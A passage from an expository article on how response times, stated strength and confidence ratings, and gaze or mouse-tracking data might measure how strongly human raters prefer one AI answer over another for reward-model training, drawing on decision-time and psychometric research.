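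*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a similar advantage in experiments on consumer choice. Predictions improved more for people whose data the researchers hadn't used than for new choices by people whose data they had. This is encouraging for reward models, which also have to generalize beyond the raters who supplied their data. But predicting more accurately which product people choose doesn't directly show that the model has measured how strongly they prefer it.

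### From quick choices to long texts

Most of these choices took no more than a few seconds. Conte, De Santis and colleagues (2023) studied slower ones in *The determinants of decision time in an ambiguous context*. Their 149 participants chose between complicated lotteries with uncertain odds and took about 12 seconds on average, including a compulsory five-second wait. The researchers used an earlier classification of the participants by the theory that best described their choices.

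The effect of preference strength on decision time varied widely between these groups. For 30 people, a large difference in value roughly halved the expected decision time. In the largest group, of 74 people, a moderate difference reduced it by about 17%. For another 38, the reduction was only a few percent. The remaining group, of only seven people, showed no effect. The exact differences are uncertain because the groups' value scales aren't directly comparable and the compulsory wait may have hidden some of the thinking time. Still, there is little reason to expect a single conversion from seconds to preference strength to work for everyone.

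Reading and setting up the problem had a larger effect on response time. The first choice in each task took about 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as later ones, because participants had to study new lotteries and pick a color to bet on. Raters also face new material in almost every comparison.

More material can also slow the decision itself. In *Information sources and congruency modulate preference based decision making processes*, people chose between groups of foods. They chose more slowly and less accurately when each group contained more foods, and the fitted drift was lower. If long answers have the same effect, a DDM would underestimate how strongly raters prefer one long answer to another.

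Laboratory participants also had a stake in the outcome. Milosavljevic's students had to eat a snack they had chosen, and many of the other participants could receive the money they picked. Raters are usually unaffected by which answer they prefer. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) warns that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing because people's attention varies.

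Konovalov and Krajbich caution that their results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions. In some tasks, a long response time may indicate careful reasoning rather than indifference. For example, a rater who spends two minutes checking a calculation may then strongly prefer the correct answer.

Differences in reading time alone could hide the effects seen in the laboratory. At 240 words per minute, ten extra words add 2.5 seconds. In the gambling task, median response times for choices that people later reversed and choices they repeated differed by less than one second. The effect of preference strength may grow when people deliberate for longer, but these experiments didn't test whether it grows enough to be detectable despite the time spent reading two pages of text.

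## Separating strength from speed, caution, reading and carelessness

A rater who clicks after four seconds may have a strong preference, but they may also be a fast reader, care little about choosing well, or not have read the answers at all. If a researcher treats speed as strength, all of these raters seem to have strong preferences. Long texts and phone calls slow raters down, which makes strong preferences look weak. Researchers can correct for some of this by comparing each response time with the time they would expect from that rater on that text, and by checking whether the rater's choices are consistent.

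### Strong preference or impatience

In the drift-diffusion model (DDM), a high drift and a low boundary both produce quick choices. Suppose a decisive rater has a drift of 3 and a boundary of 1, and an impatient rater has a drift of 1 and a boundary of 0.6. The DDM formulas give almost the same average time for both:

| | Decisive rater | Impatient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Drift (preference strength) | 3 | 1 |
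| Boundary (caution) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Mean decision time | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation of decision time | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Chance of picking the less preferred answer | 0.25% | 23% |
| Chance of choosing the same answer twice | 99.5% | 64% |

A researcher who knew only the impatient rater's average decision time and assumed a boundary of 1 would estimate a preference strength of 3.1, about three times the true value. Using the choices as well reduces this error but doesn't remove it. The ratio of average signed choice to mean decision time gives the drift divided by the boundary, which for the impatient rater is 1.67 instead of 1. Dividing by the boundary does no harm if all raters are equally cautious, because it multiplies every strength by the same number. Otherwise, it exaggerates the preferences of impatient raters.

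The two raters differ much more in consistency than in speed. The impatient rater picks the answer they like less in almost a quarter of comparisons, and the decisive rater in about 1 in 400. If a rater's caution stays about the same from one pair to the next, a company can detect this difference by repeating twenty different pairs once each, instead of showing the same pair dozens of times. If the preferences were equally strong on all twenty pairs, the impatient rater would contradict themselves on about seven, and the decisive rater probably on none.

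Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a rater is impatient. A careful rater with a boundary of 1, given twenty close pairs that each have a drift of 0.2, would contradict themselves on nearly half of them, but would take about three times as long per decision. Inconsistent choices therefore suggest impatience or carelessness if they are fast, and weak preferences if they are slow.

### Estimating caution and reading time

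The impatient rater's times also vary more, although the average is almost the same. EZ-diffusion, a simplified version of the DDM, uses this difference in variance to estimate drift, boundary and non-decision time from only the share of correct choices and the mean and variance of the response times.

The share of correct choices gives the product of drift and boundary. The variance of the response times then separates the two, because at any given accuracy a higher drift makes the times less variable. If two raters are equally accurate but the first has a quarter of the second's standard deviation in response times, the method gives the first rater twice the drift. It uses the mean response time only to find the non-decision time, by subtracting the predicted decision time from the mean.

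Suppose the impatient rater also spends exactly 2 units of time reading each pair. Their mean response time rises from 0.32 to 2.32, but their accuracy and the standard deviation of their response times stay the same. EZ-diffusion would still give a drift of 1 and a boundary of 0.6, and would count the extra 2 units as reading time.

In simulations, the method's estimates were almost unbiased, but they varied considerably with 50 choices per person and much less with 250. Comparisons of AI answers would be harder, because variation in reading time adds to the variation in decision time. If the decisive rater's reading time had a standard deviation of only 0.5 units, EZ-diffusion would estimate their drift as 1.8 instead of 3 and their boundary as 1.7 instead of 1.

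Mixing strong and weak preferences causes a similar error. In simulations where drift varied widely from trial to trial, the method substantially underestimated the average drift, and more data didn't help. The method also requires correct answers, which preferences don't have. A researcher could treat the answer a rater picks most often as correct, but that requires repeated judgments. Using the answer most raters prefer avoids the repetition but makes anyone with unusual taste look inaccurate. EZ-diffusion is therefore better suited to comparing the caution of raters who judged the same pairs than to measuring the strength of one preference.

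### Adjusting for the rater and the text

Researchers in educational testing have a similar problem with exam questions. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives the example of one student who adds 375 and 229 in 9 seconds and another who adds 375, 229, 58 and 79 in 13 seconds. The second student took more time but may well have worked faster.

The usual way to separate the person's speed from the work that the question requires is a model from van der Linden (2005), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*:

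ln t_ij = β_i − τ_j + ε_ij

Here t_ij is the time person j takes on item i, β_i is the item's time intensity, or how much work it requires, and τ_j is the person's speed. The noise ε_ij is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1/α_i², which can differ between items. Because the model uses logarithms, a fast person takes the same fraction of the usual time on every item. The model is hierarchical because a second level describes how speed and ability are related across people and how time intensity and difficulty are related across items.

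For example, suppose raters usually take 60 seconds to compare a pair of AI answers. A quick rater who typically needs three-quarters of the usual time should take about 45 seconds, and a slow rater who needs 1.5 times the usual time should take about 90. If the quick rater takes 30 seconds and the slow one takes 60, both are a third faster than expected. Their residuals, the part of the log time that the model doesn't explain, are both about −0.41. The raw times alone would make the quick rater's preference look much stronger.

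The residual measures strength better than the raw time does, but only if the researcher estimates β carefully. When one answer is plainly better, everyone who judges the pair will be quick. If the researcher estimates β from those times, the estimate will imply that the pair requires little work, and the residuals will look ordinary even though everyone has a strong preference. For preference data, β should therefore reflect only things like the number of words and the type of task. Most researchers would have to estimate it that way anyway, because most pairs have only one rater.

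Subtracting a rater's usual speed has a similar drawback. It removes any tendency the rater has to hold stronger preferences than other people, so the residuals are useful for comparing preferences within one rater but not between raters.

Long or technical answers take longer to read, which makes preferences look weaker. Sawarni and colleagues note that non-decision time in language tasks may depend on the text. But a researcher can't correct for this by subtracting the time needed to read every word, because raters may stop early. Reading two 300-word answers takes 150 seconds at 240 words per minute, but a rater may click after 20 seconds because one answer opens by refusing to help. Subtracting 150 seconds would give a negative decision time. The short reading time is also evidence of a strong preference, since the rater read less because the preference was clear.

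The way work is assigned can also distort comparisons between raters. Van der Linden describes an adaptive test, which gives harder questions to students who do well. Ability and speed were unrelated, but more able students spent longer on the test because harder questions tended to require more work. If a company sent its hardest comparisons to its best raters, they would also take longer, and their longer times would wrongly suggest weak preferences.

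### Practice, fatigue and interruptions

The hierarchical model assumes that each person works at a constant speed, but raters probably get faster as they learn the guidelines and the screen layout. Their later preferences then look stronger than their earlier ones. Fatigue can make preferences look weaker if a tired rater reads more slowly, or stronger if the rater stops caring and chooses on less evidence.

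If the comparisons come in random order, the strength of preference shouldn't depend on when a pair appears in the session, so a trend in the residuals points to practice or fatigue. Repeated pairs can help tell these apart, since a rater's answers to them should become less consistent if the rater has stopped caring, but not if the rater has become faster through practice.

Van der Linden cites a study of a real test in which speed changed negligibly, though a rater may work for much longer than an exam lasts. *Modeling the Intraindividual Relation of Ability and Speed within a Test* (2024) describes an extension by Fox and Marianti that lets each person's speed change during a test. Software for fitting this family of models, such as the package described in *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times*, can also flag people and responses that fit poorly.

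An interruption makes even a strong preference look like indifference. Suppose a rater takes 30 seconds on each of 99 comparisons and 630 seconds on another because of a ten-minute phone call. The call raises their mean time by 20% but their geometric mean, which averages times on a logarithmic scale, by only 3%. The geometric mean is therefore a better estimate of the rater's usual speed, but the interrupted comparison still looks extremely close. A web page can log whether the rater switched tabs or stopped moving the mouse. The researcher can then discard that response time and keep the choice, which the call probably didn't affect.

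### Clicks too fast to be real choices

Careless clicking does more damage, because the choice itself is uninformative. Educational researchers call an answer a rapid guess if it came too quickly for the person to have read and considered the question. According to *Rapid‐guessing behavior* (Wise, 2017), very short response times indicate disengagement in both high-stakes and low-stakes tests. In high-stakes tests, people often guess rapidly because they are running out of time, while in low-stakes tests rapid guesses tend to be scattered throughout.

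Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed a simple measure of effort in 2005:

SB_ij = 1 if t_ij ≥ T_i, and 0 otherwise

RTE_j = (SB_1j + SB_2j + … + SB_kj) / k

T_i is the time threshold for item i. SB stands for solution behavior, which means that the person took long enough to have tried the item. Response-time effort, RTE_j, is the share of the k items on which person j showed solution behavior. A rater with 10 rapid clicks in 200 comparisons would have a response-time effort of 0.95.

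The simplest threshold is one fixed time for every item, such as three seconds, but some items need more time than others. Another option is a fixed share of the item's average time. With a share of 10%, the threshold for a pair that takes 90 seconds on average would be 9 seconds.

On a multiple-choice test, researchers can check a response-time threshold against the answer key, because rapid guesses should be right about as often as chance predicts. For preferences, choices faster than the threshold should match the rater's repeated judgments only about half the time, provided the answers swap sides at random. If they match much more often, some of those fast choices are genuine.

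*An Application of Item Response Time* (2006) introduces a test-scoring model that gives a rapid guess the same chance of being right whatever the test-taker's ability, so the guess doesn't affect the ability estimate. A reward model could likewise treat a rapid click as a coin flip, which would remove its influence on training.

Without such a correction, using speed as a measure of strength gives random clicks far too much influence. Suppose 5% of labels are random clicks after 3 seconds, and the rest are careful choices that take 30 seconds. Half of the random clicks favor the wrong answer, so with equal weights they make up 2.5% of the total. A researcher might instead weight each label by one divided by its time, because the DDM's most likely drift for a single choice is proportional to that value. Each random click then counts ten times as much as a careful choice. Random clicks get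 about 34% of the total weight, and those favoring the wrong answer get 17%.

A minimum response time would remove fast, careless clicks, but it would also remove some of the strongest real preferences, such as that of a rater who immediately sees that an answer is in the wrong language. It would miss a rater who watches television for a minute and then clicks at random, though that slow click would look like a weak preference and get little weight.

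Nearby responses can help distinguish a lapse from a quick but genuine choice. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) models people as switching between an engaged state and a lapsed one. When they are engaged, the drift depends on the difference in expected reward between the options. When they lapse, the drift is zero, so the choice is random. The state on one trial affects the probability of each state on the next.

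They applied the model to people with and without depression who had to tell apart two very similar cartoon faces and were rewarded more often for identifying one of them. Brain activity was related to how people made decisions in the engaged state but not in the lapsed state, which is some evidence that the model separates two real kinds of behavior. In a rater's data, such a model could treat a three-second click as more credible among careful judgments than in a run of twenty such clicks.

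### Estimating carelessness from choices

Companies can also look for careless raters without using response times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a rater judges each pair carefully with probability η, the rater's level of commitment, and otherwise flips a coin. If a careful rater would pick A with probability p, then

P(rater picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

The usual check for carelessness is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, but this works poorly when preferences are divided. Suppose careful raters and the expert each have a 60% chance of preferring A on every pair. A rater who is always careful would agree with the expert 52% of the time, and a rater who flips coins would agree 50%. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels per rater for three of the four public datasets they examined.

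They propose showing each rater some pairs twice instead. A careful rater gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2, and a coin-flipper does so with probability 1/2, so

P(same answer twice) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

If δ is 0.2, a fully committed rater repeats 90% of their choices, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 82%. The check works even if raters disagree with each other. The answers should swap positions when a pair is repeated, though, or a rater who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly consistent.

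Repeated choices can't distinguish carelessness from unstable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 68% of their choices, which implies that η(1 − δ) is 0.36. The raters could have been careful every time but had unstable preferences, with a δ of 0.64, or they could have had perfectly stable preferences but chosen at random 64% of the time. Liu and colleagues don't use response times, but these could help, because careless clicks are often fast and close decisions tend to be slow.

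Repeating pairs is impractical when the raters are ordinary chatbot users, who occasionally see two answers to their own question and pick one. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of different quality. If attentive users prefer the better model's answer 70% of the time, a user who picks it only half the time may be clicking at random. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. Training only on labels from attentive users improved results in their experiments.

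This needs many choices per user, since someone flipping a coin has about a 17% chance of picking the better model at least 7 times out of 10. The company also needs to know how often attentive users prefer the better model. A user who picks it 60% of the time could be fully attentive if that rate is 60%, or only 20% attentive if it is 100%. Cai and Li suggest that experts could estimate the rate from a few tens of examples. But with 50 examples, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, which is large when the true rate may be only 10 points above chance.

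The method can also mistake unusual taste for carelessness. A user who likes short answers may pick the weaker model about half the time, just as a random clicker would. Response times could help tell them apart, because a random clicker's speed shouldn't depend on how the two answers differ. If a user chooses faster when one answer is much shorter than the other, even among pairs with the same combined length, their choices probably reflect a real preference.

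## What stated ratings of strength and confidence measure

A company can also ask raters how strong their preference is, or how sure they are of their choice. It then doesn't need to separate thinking time from reading time. But raters differ in what they mean by "much better", and their confidence partly depends on how long they took to choose.

### The HelpSteer2 scale

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset from the chip company Nvidia in which raters compared two answers and rated how strongly they preferred one, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero because the researchers wanted raters to look closely at small differences instead of calling a tie. Raters could also reject both answers.

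The guidelines define three levels of strength:

| Rating | When raters should use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | The difference is minor or a matter of taste. Both answers are equally correct and follow the instructions equally well. |
| Better | One answer is clearly better, but the other is still appropriate. For example, both are correct but one is clearer. |
| Much better | One answer is correct and the other isn't, only one follows the instructions, or they differ greatly in readability and formatting. |

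If the answers seem tied, raters should prefer the shorter one. Some "slightly better" ratings therefore record a tie-breaking rule instead of a preference.

Written definitions help raters use the scale the same way, but they also change what it measures. A wrong publication date and a lethal drug dose both make an answer incorrect, so a rater who follows the guidelines should call the correct alternative "much better" in either case. The rating reflects the kind of fault more than how much the rater cares about it, and the top level covers a very wide range of preference strengths.

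Even with definitions, raters often disagreed. Three to five people rated most pairs, and their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped pairs where even those differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Most of this improvement comes from deleting disagreements, so it doesn't show that raters share an understanding of the scale.

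This kind of filtering can also delete the strong preferences that matter most. Suppose one of three raters notices a dangerous medical error and rates the safe answer "much better", while the other two miss it and rate the dangerous answer "slightly better". The ratings are 3, −1 and −1, so the researchers would drop the pair. If four of five raters missed the error, the dataset would record a slight preference for the dangerous answer.

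### Unequal steps and different habits

Averaging the ratings treats the steps between them as equal. If a rater uses "slightly better" for a gap of 0.2 units of utility and "much better" for a gap of 5, the second preference is 25 times as strong, but the scale counts it as three times as strong.

According to *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, some people favor the low end of a confidence scale and others the high end, and they can do so deliberately. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that on a scale from "sure A" to "sure B", overconfident people choose the two extremes more often and the middle less often.

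Suppose one rater says "much better" whenever the gap in how much they like two options exceeds 3 units, and another says it only when the gap exceeds 8. If both feel a gap of 5, they will give different ratings even though their preferences are equally strong. Comparing ratings only within each rater avoids this problem, as long as the rater's habits stay the same. But as with response times, these comparisons can't show which raters feel more strongly overall.

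Leaving out the tie option can distort the preference strengths that a reward model learns from choices. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that raters who would have called a tie pick an answer at random when they can't. If raters would call a tie in half of all comparisons between equally good answers, the paper's formula implies that a model fitted to forced choices would estimate a true reward gap of 1 as 0.77 and a true gap of 3 as 2.54.

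Forced choices may still pick up small differences. The HelpSteer2 raters also scored each answer separately for helpfulness, and in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, the combined preference ratings favored one answer. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons pick up smaller differences than separate scores do. But chance would also produce some of these preferences. If raters chose at random which answer was "slightly better", three raters would all agree 25% of the time, and at least three of four would agree 62.5% of the time.

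### How stable stated strength is

If "much better" means a stronger preference than "slightly better", raters should repeat their "much better" choices more often. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to 37 percentage points, even if all 75 comparisons are treated as independent. Some of the changes may have been small, because the researchers counted a switch to "about the same", the midpoint of the five-point scale, as a failure to repeat the preference.

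In principle, a retest can also measure how far apart the points on a scale are. Ignoring ties, a rater who repeats 58.6% of "slightly better" choices picks the preferred answer about 71% of the time, and one who repeats 73.9% of "much better" choices does so about 85% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, these rates give gaps of 0.9 and 1.7, so "much better" would be about twice as strong as "slightly better", which matches the usual coding of 2 and 1. With only 29 "slightly better" comparisons, however, the smaller gap could easily be zero.

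Because the weaker ratings were unstable, the researchers used only "much better" pairs in their reward-model experiments. This left 291 of the 673 judgments in which participants had preferred one answer. This restriction probably made the labels more reliable, but it removed most of the close comparisons that a reward model has to learn to judge.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Psychologists evaluate confidence ratings by their calibration and their metacognitive sensitivity. A person is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80 of every 100 answers they call "80% sure" are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

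Fleming and Lau describe someone who gets 60% of quiz questions right and reports 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person is badly overconfident, but their ratings perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone with the same accuracy who always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings can't be used to tell which answers are right.

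A common score for such ratings is the Brier score, the average of (f − c)², where f is the stated probability and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, so the calibrated person, at 0.240, scores slightly better than the overconfident person, at 0.262. But a researcher who knew the overconfident person's habits could turn those ratings into a perfect score by recoding 90% as 100% and 80% as 0%. No recoding could make the calibrated person's ratings informative. Sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration for preference data, because a company can correct poor calibration afterward.

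One measure of sensitivity, the area under the type 2 ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. If someone reports high confidence in 80% of their right answers and 40% of their wrong ones, the value is 0.7. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that this measure doesn't depend on whether a person generally prefers high or low ratings. But it tends to rise when the task gets easier, even if the person's insight hasn't improved.

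Fleming and Lau therefore recommend a measure called meta-d′, which builds on d′. D′ measures how well a person can tell two kinds of stimulus apart, in units of the noise in their evidence. A person with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward either response is right 84% of the time. An ideal observer uses all their evidence when rating their confidence, and researchers can calculate how well that confidence would separate right from wrong answers at each value of d′. A person's meta-d′ is the d′ of the ideal observer whose confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as the person's does.

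If the person has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.4, the ratio is 0.7. Their confidence is only as informative as that of an ideal observer who is right 76% of the time. Fleming and Lau interpret this as the person losing 30% of the available evidence between the choice and the confidence rating.

The method assumes that all questions are about equally hard, but some pairs of AI answers are easy to choose between and others are nearly tied. Like EZ-diffusion, it also requires questions that have right answers. In matters of taste, a choice can be right only by fitting the rater's own preferences, so researchers need to measure those preferences separately. Lee and Coricelli had people rate the same options more than once and measured certainty by how consistent those ratings were, as well as by the certainty people reported.

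### Confidence in choices between snacks

De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (2013) used bids to measure preferences in *Confidence in value-based choice*. They analyzed data from 20 people who had fasted for four hours and then made 340 choices between snacks in a brain scanner. After each choice, participants used a slider from 1 to 6 to rate their confidence that it was "the right one for you". They later bid up to £3 for each snack, in an auction designed to reward honest bids. A choice counted as right if the person had picked the snack they later bid more for.

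People were more likely to pick the snack they valued more when they reported high confidence, even when the difference in bids was the same. Taking confidence into account improved the prediction of choices for 19 of the 20 people.

Confidence was a weaker measure of preference strength. On average, the difference between the two bids explained only 17.7% of the variance in a person's confidence ratings. Bids are imperfect measures too, so preference strength probably explains more than this, but much of the variation must come from something else.

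De Martino and colleagues explain confidence with a race model, in which evidence for each snack accumulates separately and confidence is the difference between the two totals at the moment of choice. Because the evidence is noisy, the same two snacks can produce a large difference on one occasion and a small one on another. Confidence would then reflect both how much the person likes each snack and how that particular comparison went.

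Participants saw every pair twice and reversed 14.7% of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 500, their initial confidence averaged 211 in choices they later reversed and 340 in choices they repeated. Low confidence predicted reversals even after the researchers controlled for the difference in bids. A company could therefore use confidence to estimate how reliable a label is, even if confidence is a poor guide to how much the rater cares.

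Incentives can also change confidence. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* describes experiments in which people were more confident when they could win money and less confident when they could lose it, even when difficulty and performance were similar. Raters who face a penalty for mistakes might report less confidence even if their preferences are no weaker.

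### Confidence that depends on time

People tend to be more confident in choices they make quickly. One explanation is that easy choices are both fast and likely to be right. *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time* (Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen, 2014) tested whether time also affects confidence directly.

Six people watched a field of moving dots and judged whether the overall motion was up or down. When they were ready, they answered by looking at one of two bars, and showed how certain they were by where along the bar they looked. Two people used only a narrow part of the bar. For motion of the same strength, people reported less certainty when they took longer to answer, even among their wrong answers.

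The researchers then slowed the decisions without detectably changing their accuracy. For five of the participants, they played the motion backward for 160 milliseconds in half of the trials with the weakest motion, to cancel some of the evidence the participants had just seen. Responses took 223 milliseconds longer on average. The experiment could have detected a change in accuracy of about 4.5 percentage points. Certainty fell by about as much as the extra time predicted.

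Kiani and colleagues conclude that people use how long a decision takes as a clue to its difficulty. The reversed motion may also have lowered certainty by adding conflicting evidence, although no participant reported noticing anything unusual. It is also unclear whether the result extends to slower and more complex decisions, such as comparing two essays.

If raters judge their confidence partly by how long they took to choose, stated confidence and response time are not independent evidence. Suppose a rater takes a long time because one answer is badly formatted, and then feels less sure because the choice took so long. Both measures would then indicate a weak preference for the same irrelevant reason.

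Correlated errors limit what a company gains by combining speed and confidence. If both measures have errors of the same size and the errors are independent, averaging them halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging reduces the variance by only 20%. Shared errors can also make speed and confidence correlate, so a correlation between them doesn't show that either one measures preference strength. A better test would compare both with something else, such as bids or repeated choices.

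Confidence and response time can share other errors. In *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets*, people choosing from a more valuable set were faster and more confident, but no more consistent. A researcher who used both measures would overestimate how strongly people prefer one excellent option over another.

Reporting how strong a preference is can affect response time. In *Dissociable components of the reward circuit are involved in appraisal versus choice*, people who rated how much they liked sets of items answered faster when they gave the lowest or highest rating than when they gave a moderate one. If raters choose an answer and report its strength with a single click, a slow response may mean they hesitated between "slightly better" and "better" rather than between the two answers. Recording the choice first and asking about strength afterward would avoid this.

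### Asking compared with timing

Recording response time costs almost nothing, but collecting a single strength rating is also cheap once the rater has read both answers. De Martino's participants had 3.5 seconds to report their confidence. At the $14 an hour that participants earned in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, that much time costs about 1.4 cents per comparison, or roughly $1,400 for 100,000 comparisons.

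Detailed ratings take much more effort than one extra question. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026), graduate students needed about an hour to compare 12 pairs of answers to coding problems on seven dimensions, even though the researchers had picked easier pairs. Saving effort is therefore a good reason to prefer response times over long questionnaires, but not over one extra question. Response times have a clearer advantage when nobody can ask that question, as with old data that include times but no strength ratings.

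Stated ratings also seem less noisy than response times. In De Martino's experiment, differences in bids explained 17.7% of the variance in confidence, while in the experiment by Milosavljevic and colleagues, differences in snack ratings explained roughly 1% to 9% of the variance in individual response times. The experiments measured value differently, so the comparison is rough. But raters comparing long texts vary in how long they read, which adds noise to response times but not directly to stated ratings.

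Stated ratings are easy to exaggerate. If a company gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better", a rater can triple their influence by always choosing it. Paid raters usually have little reason to exaggerate, but users who want a chatbot to share their political views might do it. Giving every rater the same total weight would remove the benefit of exaggerating every preference, but a rater could still exaggerate on the few comparisons they cared about and choose "slightly better" on the rest.

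Response times are harder to exaggerate only while raters don't know the company uses them. Once they know, they can make a preference look strong by clicking quickly. Raters who earn a fixed amount per comparison already have a reason to click quickly.

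## Re-reading, gaze and mouse movement

Response time doesn't show how a rater spent that time. Suppose two raters each take 90 seconds to compare two answers. One reads both answers once and chooses. The other skims them in 30 seconds, then goes back and forth between them for a minute. The second rater is probably less sure, but only a record of what each rater looked at would show the difference.

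### Recording where a rater looks

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate which point on the screen a person is looking at. Software then groups these estimates into fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, recorded gaze 250 times a second and counted a fixation when the gaze stayed within one degree for at least 100 milliseconds. Their average error was 0.76 degrees, or about 8 millimeters on the screen. This is precise enough to tell which of two images someone is viewing, but in a page of text 8 millimeters covers several letters, and a small vertical error can put the gaze on the wrong line. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, had to correct for such errors when they recorded people reading AI answers.

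Webcams are cheaper but less precise. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used WebGazer, which estimates gaze from an ordinary webcam after a short calibration. The study required a calibration accuracy of only 70%, as a compromise between the amount of data and its quality.

A third method needs only a mouse. Software blurs the text except for a small area around the cursor, so people have to move the mouse to read. *Using MoTR to Probe Agreement Processing in Russian* (Oğuz, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a web page records the cursor's position 20 times a second. The software assigns each position to the nearest word and adds up the time spent there. Readers can skip words or go back, as in normal reading. Grammatical errors had larger effects on reading times with this method than in an earlier eye-tracking experiment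 with similar sentences. *MouseView.js* reports that a similar tool gave results close to those of eye tracking when people explored a display deliberately, but missed reflexive glances.

Reading through a small moving window is also slower, and raters may re-read less because they have to move the mouse to look back at a phrase.

### Re-reading and agreement

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, used blurred text to build PreferRead, a dataset of 1,000 pairs of AI answers. They recruited 300 people online, who each judged which answer was more helpful in ten pairs, so that every pair had three raters. The two answers in a pair had about 270 words in total on average.

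In 54% of comparisons, raters went back to the prompt or an answer after leaving it. They re-read the answer they chose in 38% of comparisons and the one they rejected in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps as a final check. In 17.7% of comparisons, they went back and forth between the two answers.

Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed were more likely to have looped. Looping is a kind of re-reading, but repeatedly comparing two answers because neither seems clearly better is different from returning once to check a choice.

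Re-reading and looping are both weakly related to agreement between raters. If the statistical tests covered about 3,000 pairs of raters, the reported results imply correlations of about 0.06. Agreeing and disagreeing raters would then differ by about 6 percentage points in how often they re-read and about 4 in how often they looped.

Reading speed was no more informative. Raters who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for raters who agreed, a difference of at most six seconds over a typical pair of answers. Individual speeds varied so much that a randomly chosen rater who disagreed would be slower than one who agreed only about 53% of the time. The tests also treated the comparisons as independent, although the same raters appear in many of them, so the results are less certain than they look.

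PreferRead measures agreement, not strength of preference. Difficult text, for example, could make raters slower and more likely to disagree, even if their preferences were no weaker than usual.

The recordings show that many raters don't finish reading. They skipped more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose, mostly near the end. Word counts therefore probably overstate reading time most when one answer is obviously bad. Few raters re-read in all ten comparisons or in none, but some re-read much more often than others, so a single instance of re-reading means more from a rater who seldom does it.

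### Total time and share of time

Taking a long time to choose suggests a weak preference, as the drift-diffusion model (DDM) predicts. Yet spending longer on one answer suggests that the rater prefers it. These claims don't conflict, because the first is about total time and the second is about how the rater divides it. If t_A and t_B are the times spent on answers A and B, then

total time = t_A + t_B

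share of time on A = t_A / (t_A + t_B)

Suppose one rater spends 20 seconds on A and 10 on B, while another spends 55 on A and 45 on B. Both probably prefer A, since both spent longer on it. The second rater took more than three times as long overall, which suggests a weaker preference. Total time can't show which answer a rater prefers, because swapping the times for A and B wouldn't change it.

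The difference in viewing time between the two options is often small. In the experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, 30 people each made 60 choices between two AI-generated images. They looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13 seconds, or 52% of the viewing time for the chosen image. The difference was consistent across people but would be easy to miss in a single choice.

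Much of the gaze bias toward the chosen image seems to arise at the end. People divided their gaze about evenly until roughly a second before they chose, then shifted it toward the image they were about to pick. By the time they pressed the key, they were looking at that image about 80% of the time. The last place they looked alone predicted their choice with 76% accuracy.

When the researchers removed this information, the other gaze measures still predicted 68% of choices. They conclude that preferences show up throughout the viewing period, but they apparently removed only the location of the last look and still counted its duration in the viewing times. If the share of gaze on the chosen image rose steadily from 50% to 80% during the final second, that image would receive 0.3 seconds more viewing time than the other in that second alone. The total difference was only 0.17 seconds, so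 the final shift could explain all of it.

Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, found that people looked longer at the snack they chose, even when the analysis excluded the last two fixations. This suggests that some of the bias begins earlier.

In other trials, the same 31 people chose the snack they would rather not eat, and they looked longer at the one they liked less. So how long people look at an option depends on the question they are asked as well as on their preference. If a company asks raters which answer is more harmful, looking longer at an answer may mean that they consider it worse.

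### Does looking cause the choice?

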